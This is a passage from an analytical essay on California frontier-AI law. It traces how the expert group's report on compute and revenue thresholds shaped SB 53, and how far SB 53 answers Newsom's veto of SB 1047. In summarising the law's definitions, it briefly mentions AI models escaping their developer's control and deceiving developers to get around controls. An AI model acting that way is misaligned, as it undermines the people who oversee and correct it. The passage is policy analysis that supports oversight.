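Impact can depend on how people use a model as well as how many people use it. The group listed employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as areas where AI can affect someone's chances in life. An impact threshold is therefore the closest of the four kinds of threshold to Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings and critical decisions.

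Both of SB 1047's conditions fall in the group's cost category, which includes training compute as well as money. Requiring a model to meet both narrowed the bill but did not add a different kind of evidence about risk.

### Matching the threshold to the law's purpose

The group advised lawmakers to first decide what they want a law to achieve. If they want to encourage start-ups, they could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent people from misusing a dangerous ability, they could select models by their scores on tests of that ability. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, they could look at how widely people use a model.

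By this principle, a law like SB 1047 should select models by testing them for dangerous abilities. But Bommasani and colleagues added three practical questions, and the answers often favour compute:

- **When does the developer know the figure?** A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. It gets test results only once it has a model to test, and learns how many people use the model only after release.
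- **Can people agree on how to measure it?** If they can't, arguments about the method may stall the law.
- **Can outsiders check it?** The group cited an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

SB 1047's first duties began before training, so neither test results nor user numbers could have decided who had to comply with them.

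Outsiders may find test results easier to check than compute, because anyone with access to the finished model can repeat the test. SB 1047's cost condition was also weak because it relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of what the compute had cost. A court could have rejected an unreasonable figure, but only if someone had challenged it.

### The group's verdicts

The group considered generic developer-level thresholds, such as headcount, "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount. A threshold based on company size might miss such developers while covering a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group objected to customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so it left room for a better-designed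 developer-level threshold.

This conclusion partly conflicts with the advice that a law could protect start-ups by exempting small companies, because the exemption would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of that risk to accept, or exempt small companies only from the more expensive duties.

Bommasani and colleagues recognised the advantages of training compute that its defenders had described, but concluded that a law should not use it alone. They repeated several technical doubts researchers had raised in 2024, including that efficiency was improving rapidly and that more computation was being used after training. They also pointed out that compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. The group thought that if lawmakers use a compute threshold "at all", it might work best as an "initial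 filter", the role Heim and Koessler had given it.

The group called compute thresholds possibly the "most attractive option" for policymakers, as Inside Global Tech reported, but it was comparing compute only with other cost-level measures. It found the size of a training dataset and the money spent harder to compare across developers. That is a stronger objection to SB 1047's $100 million condition than to its compute condition.

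The group saw test results and downstream impact as more promising because they are closer to what safety laws are meant to control, but it was unclear which tests lawmakers could trust. The group hoped to learn from testing by government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. It also mentioned companies' safety frameworks, in which developers set levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger precautions.

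Impact is also difficult to measure, because a developer that publishes a model's weights may not know who is using the model or for what. The group suggested that services hosting models for download, or running them for customers, could publish figures on their use. It wanted policymakers to help build these sources of information so that thresholds based on tests or impact would become practical.

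The group thought officials should be able to change both the threshold a law sets and the measure it uses. It gave the European Union's AI Act as an example, under which the regulator may consider not only training compute but also a model's test results, energy use, training data or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also warn about a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the number of operations but not replace compute with another measure.

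### How far the group agreed with Newsom

These conclusions support much of Newsom's criticism. The group agreed that compute and cost are weak proxies for risk, that smaller developers can build important models, and that rules must keep up with the technology. It went further than Newsom by calling for replaceable measures. In his letter, he asked for adaptability but did not explain how a law could achieve it.

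But unlike Newsom, the group did not present thresholds and the evaluation of "actual risks" as alternatives. It called thresholds "imperfect but necessary". If a law covers every model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, that level is also a threshold that someone has to choose.

The scoping chapter barely addresses Newsom's most specific claim, that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. DeepSeek is a small company, but its best-known model is large and general-purpose. The group came closest to addressing the claim when it observed that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute. It did not discuss a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

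The group also did not consider whether a law limited to the largest models would give people a false sense of security. It had a related worry that when a developer discloses how it tested a model, the public might take this as an assurance that the model is safe.

### The evidence Newsom had asked for

The group based its account of where AI was heading mainly on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which was written by 96 experts led by Bengio. According to that report, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and the size of training datasets about two and a half times. Experts disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the group did not make its own forecast.

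The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since the report's March draft. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The companies were reporting on their own products, but they had little obvious reason to exaggerate this kind of risk to regulators. Both examples involved large developers' most capable models, which SB 1047 was aimed at.

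Bommasani and colleagues also accepted more kinds of evidence than some of the bill's opponents had, counting simulations, forecasts and historical comparisons as well as harms that had already happened. They observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. They also noted that oil companies' researchers had predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago, and thought independent scrutiny of such work could have helped governments act sooner.

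This makes it harder to argue that California should wait for demonstrated harm before regulating. It does not show that SB 1047 had enough evidence behind it, and the group took no position on that question. The group was unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right, but wrote that the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they were.

### Which harms the group considered

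The group took its survey of harms from the same international report, which divides them into three categories. Malicious use ranges from financial scams with cloned voices to biological attacks. Malfunctions happen when people use a model as intended but it still does harm, for instance by treating a group of people unfairly or escaping human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include lost jobs, threats to privacy and dependence on a few suppliers.

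SB 1047's critical harms were a small part of this list, and other harms were better documented. The group reported established evidence for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. It described the evidence for AI-assisted hacking, AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI as growing but unclear. Someone who wanted a law on everyday harms could fairly cite this comparison. But a less certain harm can deserve attention if it would be much worse, and the group did not advise leaving catastrophes until later.

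Bommasani and colleagues gave decisions about hiring and government benefits as examples of high-stakes uses that an impact threshold could account for. They did not propose rules for either. The duties of employers and benefits agencies would have fallen under the use-based laws that the group had left out of its scope.

The group's recommendation on incident reporting was even narrower. It suggested that the government run an adverse event reporting system, which collects reports of harm from products already in use, as federal agencies do for vaccines and aircraft. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The group advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because systems in other fields had required too much reporting and risked burying the important reports. Officials could add more harms later, as California has expanded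 its data breach law several times.

A reporting system could start with any clearly defined harm, such as deaths or wrongful denials of benefits by an AI system, and would not have to be limited to catastrophes. The group did not say which harms should come first. It mentioned damage to life, property or financial interests as possible ways to define an incident, and these could cover far more than mass casualties. It also wanted reports to go to regulators with expertise in the relevant field, since they might already have the legal power to act.

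### Disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblowers

The group wrote more about what developers should disclose than about thresholds. It wanted more public information about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and about how people use the models afterward. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release.

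Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify" because companies may mislead the public, as tobacco companies did about smoking. They recommended a safe harbour for outside researchers who test models in the public interest, since companies' terms of service often prohibit this testing. They also suggested that whistleblower protection could cover good-faith reports of danger even when a company has not broken the law, and raised the possibility of extending it to contractors.

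SB 1047 had also included published safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protection. The group did not recommend the bill's more restrictive measure, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Criticism of the draft and what changed

Commenters on the draft all accepted that compute thresholds had serious flaws. Some still thought them useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, giving their own views, defended compute as an "excellent initial filter". They wanted the group to recommend pairing it with tests of what a model can do, which follow risk more closely.

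They also proposed adding four questions to the group's three practical ones: how well a measure tracks the risk, how easily companies can evade it, how clearly companies can tell whether it applies to them, and whether it will stay accurate as technology changes. In their view, compute is a clear measure that is hard to evade, but tests of ability adapt better as technology changes.

Arnold and Bernardo thought that debates about AI laws focused too often on the threshold itself. A legislature could instead exempt certain groups, give them lighter duties, or release a model from some requirements once experience showed that it did not contribute to the risk in question. The last option would have addressed one of the stronger objections to SB 1047, which applied most of its duties to a large model even if the model was harmless. The final scoping chapter did not adopt that option and still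 listed only three practical tests.

In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of relying only on compute and put more emphasis on updating thresholds. It added distillation and efficiency gains to its reasons, and acknowledged that it is difficult to assign duties for altered copies of a model. The group had moved somewhat closer to Newsom's position on compute since March. It summarised the comments without naming who had sent them, so it is hard to tell which ones changed its mind.

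Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, warned that protecting AI companies from liability would be risky while the size of the danger was uncertain. The expert group then clarified that its proposed safe harbour was for independent researchers, not for developers. Arnold and colleagues also urged protection for employees who disclose a risk to public safety when no law or company policy has been broken. The group suggested that lawmakers consider a similar protection.

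The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties organisation, praised the draft's focus on transparency but feared that vague requirements would produce token disclosures. It wanted developers to give qualified outsiders access to models before release. It also suggested reports at regular intervals, because small updates can add up to a considerable change even if none seems important enough for a new report. The expert group's list of changes does not mention regular reports, but it does mention the center's concern that forcing companies to disclose information could violate the First Amendment. The final version notes that courts are more likely to uphold requirements limited to uncontroversial facts.

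Several commenters questioned whether California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. A lack of expertise would be a particular problem for thresholds based on tests, because officials would have to judge whether a developer had chosen a suitable test and tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Comparing a reported compute total with 10^26 operations takes much less skill.

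## How did the expert report shape SB 53?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before the expert group published its draft. In July he rebuilt the bill around the group's recommendations, and in September he narrowed it to meet opponents' objections. The law that Newsom signed on 29 September uses most of the tools the group recommended, but several are weaker than in the July version.

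### The bill before the report

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a provision creating a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 had contained versions of both, so neither idea came from the report.

The Senate passed this version on 28 May by 37 votes to 0, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because the bill did not yet require any company to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

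### The July rewrite

On 8 July, three weeks after the group published its final report, Wiener added a set of transparency duties to SB 53. In its analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new version as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

The bill now applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It would have required the developer to publish a safety and security protocol explaining "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risk, reduced that risk and protected its models from theft. The developer would also have had to publish the results of its risk assessments whenever it released a model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Members of the public could also have sent in reports.

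Like the report, the July version of SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers could release a model that posed a catastrophic risk as long as they published their reasons.

The committee then compared the bill with the report and asked for more. Wiener agreed to these amendments, among others:

- Developers would publish their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they would act, and tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one.
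- They would disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, although the bill would not require them to be able to.
- If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
- From 2030, independent auditors would check every year whether developers were following their own protocols.
- The duties would apply only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.
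- Maximum penalties would range from $10,000 for a minor, unknowing violation to $10 million for a repeated, knowing one that created a serious danger.

The committee took the idea of capability thresholds from company documents that the group had quoted. Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote something similar about biological threats. Since the companies already used such thresholds, the committee thought they should publish them so outside experts could check the results.

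The audits were the most ambitious amendment. The committee compared letting developers evaluate themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It recognized that few firms were qualified to audit AI developers, an objection also raised in comments on the group's draft, but replied that governments can help a useful market grow and that a 2030 start date would give auditors time to prepare. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

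### The September narrowing

Wiener released the next major version of the bill on 5 September. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that he had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". He removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred local governments from making their own rules for frontier models.

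Two changes reduced the number of models and companies that the main duties covered. Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also dropped models below the compute threshold. Under the July version, a large developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would also have had to address its smaller foundation models in its protocol or justify leaving them out as harmless.

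The list of dangers also became shorter. In July it included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, that description excludes a model that helps a criminal gang sabotage a power grid if the gang directs the attack.

The July version had also required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. They now have to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and kept them for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General.

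The committee approved the narrower bill on 11 September by 12 votes to 1, and the full Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September. The official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), records that Newsom approved the bill on 29 September.

The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals that would have mandated outside audits and a "kill switch". Wiener did drop audits from SB 53, but it was SB 1047 that would have required a kill switch. The July version of SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they had a way to shut down their models.

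### What the enacted law requires

SB 53 is formally called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. Only models designed for general-purpose output count as foundation models under the law.

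The total includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. The definition therefore partly accounts for the recent shift towards post-training, but it excludes the computation used to run the model and does not explain how to treat distillation.

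A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The developer must itself have used, or plan to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not seem to qualify. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

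Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
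- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's instructions for making a weapon by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the models it uses internally, among other topics. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. The law does not set a minimum standard for these precautions.

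SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

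**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public.

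SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

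A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law but apparently would not face the fine.

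### Which recommendations became law

The table compares the group's main recommendations and suggestions with SB 53 as amended on 16 July and as enacted.

| Recommendation or suggestion | Version of 16 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how developers manage risks and protect their models | Protocol written "in specific detail" | Framework describing the company's general approach; large frontier developers only |
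| Publish the results of tests before release | Results, the reasons behind them, and how much access outside testers had | Summaries of assessments and results; large frontier developers only |
| Oversee models that companies use internally | Assessments published online | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Encourage independent evaluation | Yearly audits from 2030 | Companies describe their own use of outside evaluators; no audits |
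| Give outside researchers a safe harbour | None, though evaluators hired by a company could warn the state | None |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers when no law has been broken, and including contractors | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents |
| Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Reports to the Attorney General; the public may report | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may report |
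| Start with a tightly defined set of harms | Broader list, including any theft of weights | Shorter list, mostly limited to actual harm |
| Do not use training compute alone | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations for basic duties; $500 million in revenue as well for the main ones |
| Make it possible to change both thresholds and measures | Attorney General could change the definition by regulation | Department of Technology advises; the Legislature decides |

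The enacted law follows the group most closely on incident reporting. It includes the recommended mix of mandatory and voluntary reports, and September's narrower list of reportable incidents is arguably closer than July's to the group's advice to start small. But the group also wrote that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, which officials can learn from before anyone is hurt. A theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone is a good example.

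The law departs furthest from the report on independent evaluation. The July audits would have checked whether a company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell, but not whether a model was dangerous. The clarity check would have been particularly useful, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. That gives it a reason to make vague promises that are hard to break, and no outside auditor will examine the wording.

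The group had recommended a safe harbour for outside researchers, but no version of the bill from July onwards included one, so the September negotiations were not the reason it was missing.

### Traces in the wording

Some of the report's influence appears only in the law's detailed wording. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Three of the items it must consider under subdivision (b) match the report's practical tests. The department must consider whether developers can tell that the law covers them before they start training or release a model, prefer simpler ways of deciding who is covered, and aim for definitions that outsiders can check. The law uses the report's term for the last of these, "external verifiability".

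The July version already included these tests, but as guidance for the Attorney General, who could have issued binding regulations. They now guide a department that can only make recommendations. The tests do not include how closely a measure tracks danger, one of the questions that Arnold and Bernardo had asked the group to add.

The Legislature also borrowed from the report in the law's findings, which explain its reasons for acting. It credits the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence" in finding (c) and cites the report by name in finding (o). Other findings repeat the executive summary almost word for word, including its principle that policymakers can protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise.

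Bommasani and colleagues called "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments for transparency. The bill's finding (h) repeats the principle but omits third-party evaluations. That phrase was already missing in July, before the committee added audits to the bill.

The Legislature also became more cautious about the evidence. In July the bill's findings referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, much as the group had. The enacted version refers only to "concern" that it could. These changes matter less than the loss of the audits because findings do not impose duties, although a court may use them to interpret a law.

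### Compute combined with revenue

SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a developer-level one, although the group had warned against using compute alone and against generic developer-level thresholds.

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the revenue threshold as an answer to the first warning. It quoted the group's view that compute works best as an initial filter, then added revenue as a second condition. This was an odd response, because a second condition exempts some of the developers that the filter catches without any closer examination of them. The $100 million figure did not come from the report either. Anthropic had mentioned it nine days before the hearing, when it published its own proposal for transparency rules.

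There is still a reasonable argument that the combination addresses both warnings. One of the group's worries was about covering huge companies that are only experimenting with AI, and SB 53 does not cover them. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model. The revenue threshold also fits the law's stated aim, in finding (k), of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

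Revenue determines only how many duties a frontier developer has, so one with $50 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. For a large frontier developer, compute works somewhat like a filter, since it determines whether the company must write a framework, and the company's own capability tests then guide its precautions.

This argument is a weaker answer to the group's other objection, that developer-level thresholds miss small companies with dangerous models. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it had significant sales, and it would not have to publish a framework or a risk assessment. Revenue may roughly indicate how widely people use a company's products, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

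In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used this objection against the bill, quoting the expert group's warning about developer-level thresholds and its example of DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's R1 model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill's compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered it whatever the company's revenue.

Another opponent, the trade association Chamber of Progress, had criticised SB 53 in July for using a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". That threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53. The $100 million in SB 53's July amendments referred to the developer's annual revenue.

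SB 53 does not use test results or downstream impact, the two measures the group found more promising, to decide whom it covers. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's law, which regulates AI by how it is used.

### Who can change the thresholds

Starting in 2027, the July version would have let the Attorney General change both the threshold and the measure behind it by regulation, as the group had wanted. The committee expected that he might eventually define a large developer by its models' capabilities.

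The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that letting the Attorney General issue new rules each year gave too much power to an office without technical expertise. They also pointed out that the bill did not require him to look at the evidence. The enacted law fixes the second problem by requiring the Department of Technology to carry out a review every year. The department can recommend a completely different measure, but any change to the definitions needs a new law.

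On this point SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047, which would have had a state agency update the compute thresholds every year. If better training methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with only 3 × 10^25 operations, the Department of Technology can tell the Legislature, but the law will not cover that model until lawmakers pass another bill and a governor signs it.

### Small developers in the drafts

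The July version included a procedure for handling the danger Newsom had described in his veto letter. If the Attorney General determined that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage the risk, but he could not bring those developers under the law himself.

This safeguard was modest because the Attorney General did not have to investigate small developers and had to report only after reaching a conclusion about them. But it did make a particular official responsible for reporting a problem and proposing a solution.

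Wiener removed the procedure in September. Finding (n), which was also in the July version, remains. It says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed, but it does not make anyone responsible for deciding when it is needed.

Other parts of the law could still provide warning of risks from small models. The Department of Technology must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which could include evidence about these models, but its task is to keep the definitions aimed at frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. The law also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models. A company that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under the law.

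### The report's influence and the industry's

Secure AI Project, one of the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill, told the committee in July that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53", and traced the bill's safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections to it. The sponsors had good reason to emphasise the connection, because they needed the governor's signature and he had commissioned the report.

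Much of the bill also came from SB 1047, and Wiener might well have proposed those parts again without the group's help. By the July hearing, New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks and incident reports, even though Newsom had commissioned the group's report only for California.

Comparing SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act helps show what the report may have added. According to the committee, SB 53 required transparency reports for released models and internal reporting channels, while the RAISE Act required neither, and the group had recommended both. SB 53 also included a process for reconsidering its definitions, which the RAISE Act lacked, and the three tests that guide California's review closely follow the report. This is the strongest evidence that the group changed the bill's content as well as helping to justify it.

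The industry's influence is easier to trace, because many of the September changes match requests in the July letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies. These groups had asked lawmakers to accept existing model cards (documents that companies publish about their models) with a high-level summary of tests and outside assessors' role, and the enacted law allows almost exactly that. Wiener also changed three provisions they had objected to: the treatment of contractors as employees, the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", and the counting of harm from a "course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

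The coalition had asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, but the September version had no such period, even though the July amendments had allowed 30 days for the least serious violations. It also failed to win its main argument, that the bill focused on the size of developers and ignored the risk of their models. Wiener responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold, which left more developers outside the main duties. The coalition remained opposed unless he amended the bill further.

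Anthropic supported the September version. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for using disclosure to apply the group's principle of "trust but verify", rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

Opponents also found support in the report. The coalition quoted its advice to be careful when disclosing specific security weaknesses, and asked for a definition of catastrophic risk closer to the group's idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The September exclusion for information available elsewhere fits that idea, and changes like it had support from both the report and the industry.

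SB 53 did not follow the expert group's emphasis on outside scrutiny when it came to audits. The group had argued that outsiders were essential to finding risks that developers miss, and the committee wrote that the audit requirement "aligned with" this emphasis. But the requirement was dropped along with the other provisions that opponents disliked. The report best explains why SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports. It does not explain why the state has to rely so heavily on companies' own accounts of whether they are keeping their promises.

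## Does SB 53 meet the objections in the veto message?

SB 53 largely meets Newsom's complaint about burdens on harmless uses and partly meets his demands for evidence and adaptability. It does little about his other objections. It still covers models based on their training compute, leaves out small and specialised ones, and has no rules for hiring, medicine or personal data.

### Size as the trigger

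In 2024 Newsom objected to SB 1047's test, which was based on a model's training cost and compute. SB 53 drops the cost threshold and keeps the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would not have covered a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, because it cost too little, but under SB 53 it is a frontier model. SB 53 therefore relies more heavily on compute to determine which models it covers than the bill Newsom vetoed did.

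Revenue, which decides whether a frontier developer has the main duties, is another measure of size.

Newsom had wanted the state to evaluate a system's "actual risks". Under SB 53, large frontier developers must explain how they define dangerous levels of ability and what they do about models that reach them. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to evaluate their models, and would have prohibited them from releasing a model if the result was bad enough. SB 53 also has no procedure for exempting a large model once its developer has shown it to be harmless, and the lack of such a procedure was one of the better criticisms of SB 1047.

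### Small and specialised models

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be designed for "generality of output". A tool that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify, however much compute its developer used.

SB 1047 had no such requirement. It would have covered a protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million, but SB 53 probably would not. Specialised scientific models generally use far less compute, so the difference may not matter for years. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 overlooked specialised models, but the definition in SB 53, which he signed, excludes them.

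SB 53's main duties also don't cover small general-purpose models, but its whistleblower rules do. Those rules refer to foundation models, not frontier models, so they protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models. An employee at a start-up that has never trained a frontier model doesn't get this protection.

New York's size-based bill went further than SB 53. Shortly before Newsom signed the California bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York's also covered spin-offs of the leading models, which can be just as risky. That would help with a small model distilled from a large one, but not with a biological model trained from scratch.

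### High-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data

SB 1047 named one high-risk setting, critical infrastructure, in its list of harms, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. The new law requires developers to state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but their duties are the same whatever uses they list, whether screening job applicants or drafting emails.

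Even a very harmful decision can fall outside the law. Suppose many hospitals use a frontier model for advice on drug doses, the model makes the same mistake in all of them, and 60 patients die. The deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but a wrong dose is not the kind of conduct the law lists, such as expert help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

SB 53 gives sensitive data little more attention. Its definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen data might count toward the $1 billion of damage that makes a risk catastrophic. But a chatbot that revealed a thousand people's medical histories would fall far short of that amount. California addresses this problem through AB 1008, which extends existing privacy protections to AI systems, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

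In Wharton's *SB 53*, the legal scholar Jon Iwry writes that the law is unique because it focuses on catastrophe, "as opposed to more familiar concerns such as bias and discrimination". He considers this a major step for AI safety. He notes that 38 states had passed more than 100 AI laws in the previous year, mostly on consumer protection and bias, and that none had the same focus on catastrophic risk. This is a good defence of SB 53, since a legislature can reasonably start with the harms that other laws miss, but it applies equally to SB 1047, which Newsom had criticised for leaving out critical decisions and sensitive data.

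### Burdens on basic functions

Newsom complained that SB 1047 would impose stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. SB 53 requires much less. A frontier developer with modest revenue must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It can put this information in the model card it would probably publish anyway. It must also report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it doesn't need an auditor or a shutdown plan.

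Large frontier developers have more duties, and their frameworks must cover every frontier model, including one that customers use only to write emails. But the law does not require particular safeguards or forbid developers to release a dangerous model.

SB 53 also helps meet the objection by covering only models designed for general output. The developer of a very large but harmless model built only for translation would have had all of SB 1047's duties, but may have none under SB 53. The same requirement excludes a large biological model.

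Iwry reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still called SB 53's burden excessive. StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* reports that supporters, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California, thought the law promoted accountability without inhibiting innovation, while critics feared that compliance could drive AI development out of the state.

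### Evidence and keeping pace

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis". On the day he signed SB 53, his office described the expert group's report as "an empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models' capabilities and risks (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). He evidently considered this objection settled. The report supplied much of the evidence he wanted, but it contained no forecast of its own and did not show that 10^26 was the right threshold.

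His office also said the Department of Technology's yearly review would keep the law up to date with technology. The department must recommend definitions that keep "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" limited to well-resourced companies. Those instructions suggest the definitions won't broaden, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicted in July that they would probably expand over time.

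The expert group cited a fourfold yearly increase in the compute that leading developers use. If that growth continues, the threshold would have to rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two to stay equally close to the frontier. After the first increase, the law would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, though the model would be as dangerous as before. If it were an open model, more people might be using it by then.

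The Legislature could refuse such an increase or choose a different measure. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, six weeks before that deadline, and news coverage of his suit mentions no published review.

### Five systems compared

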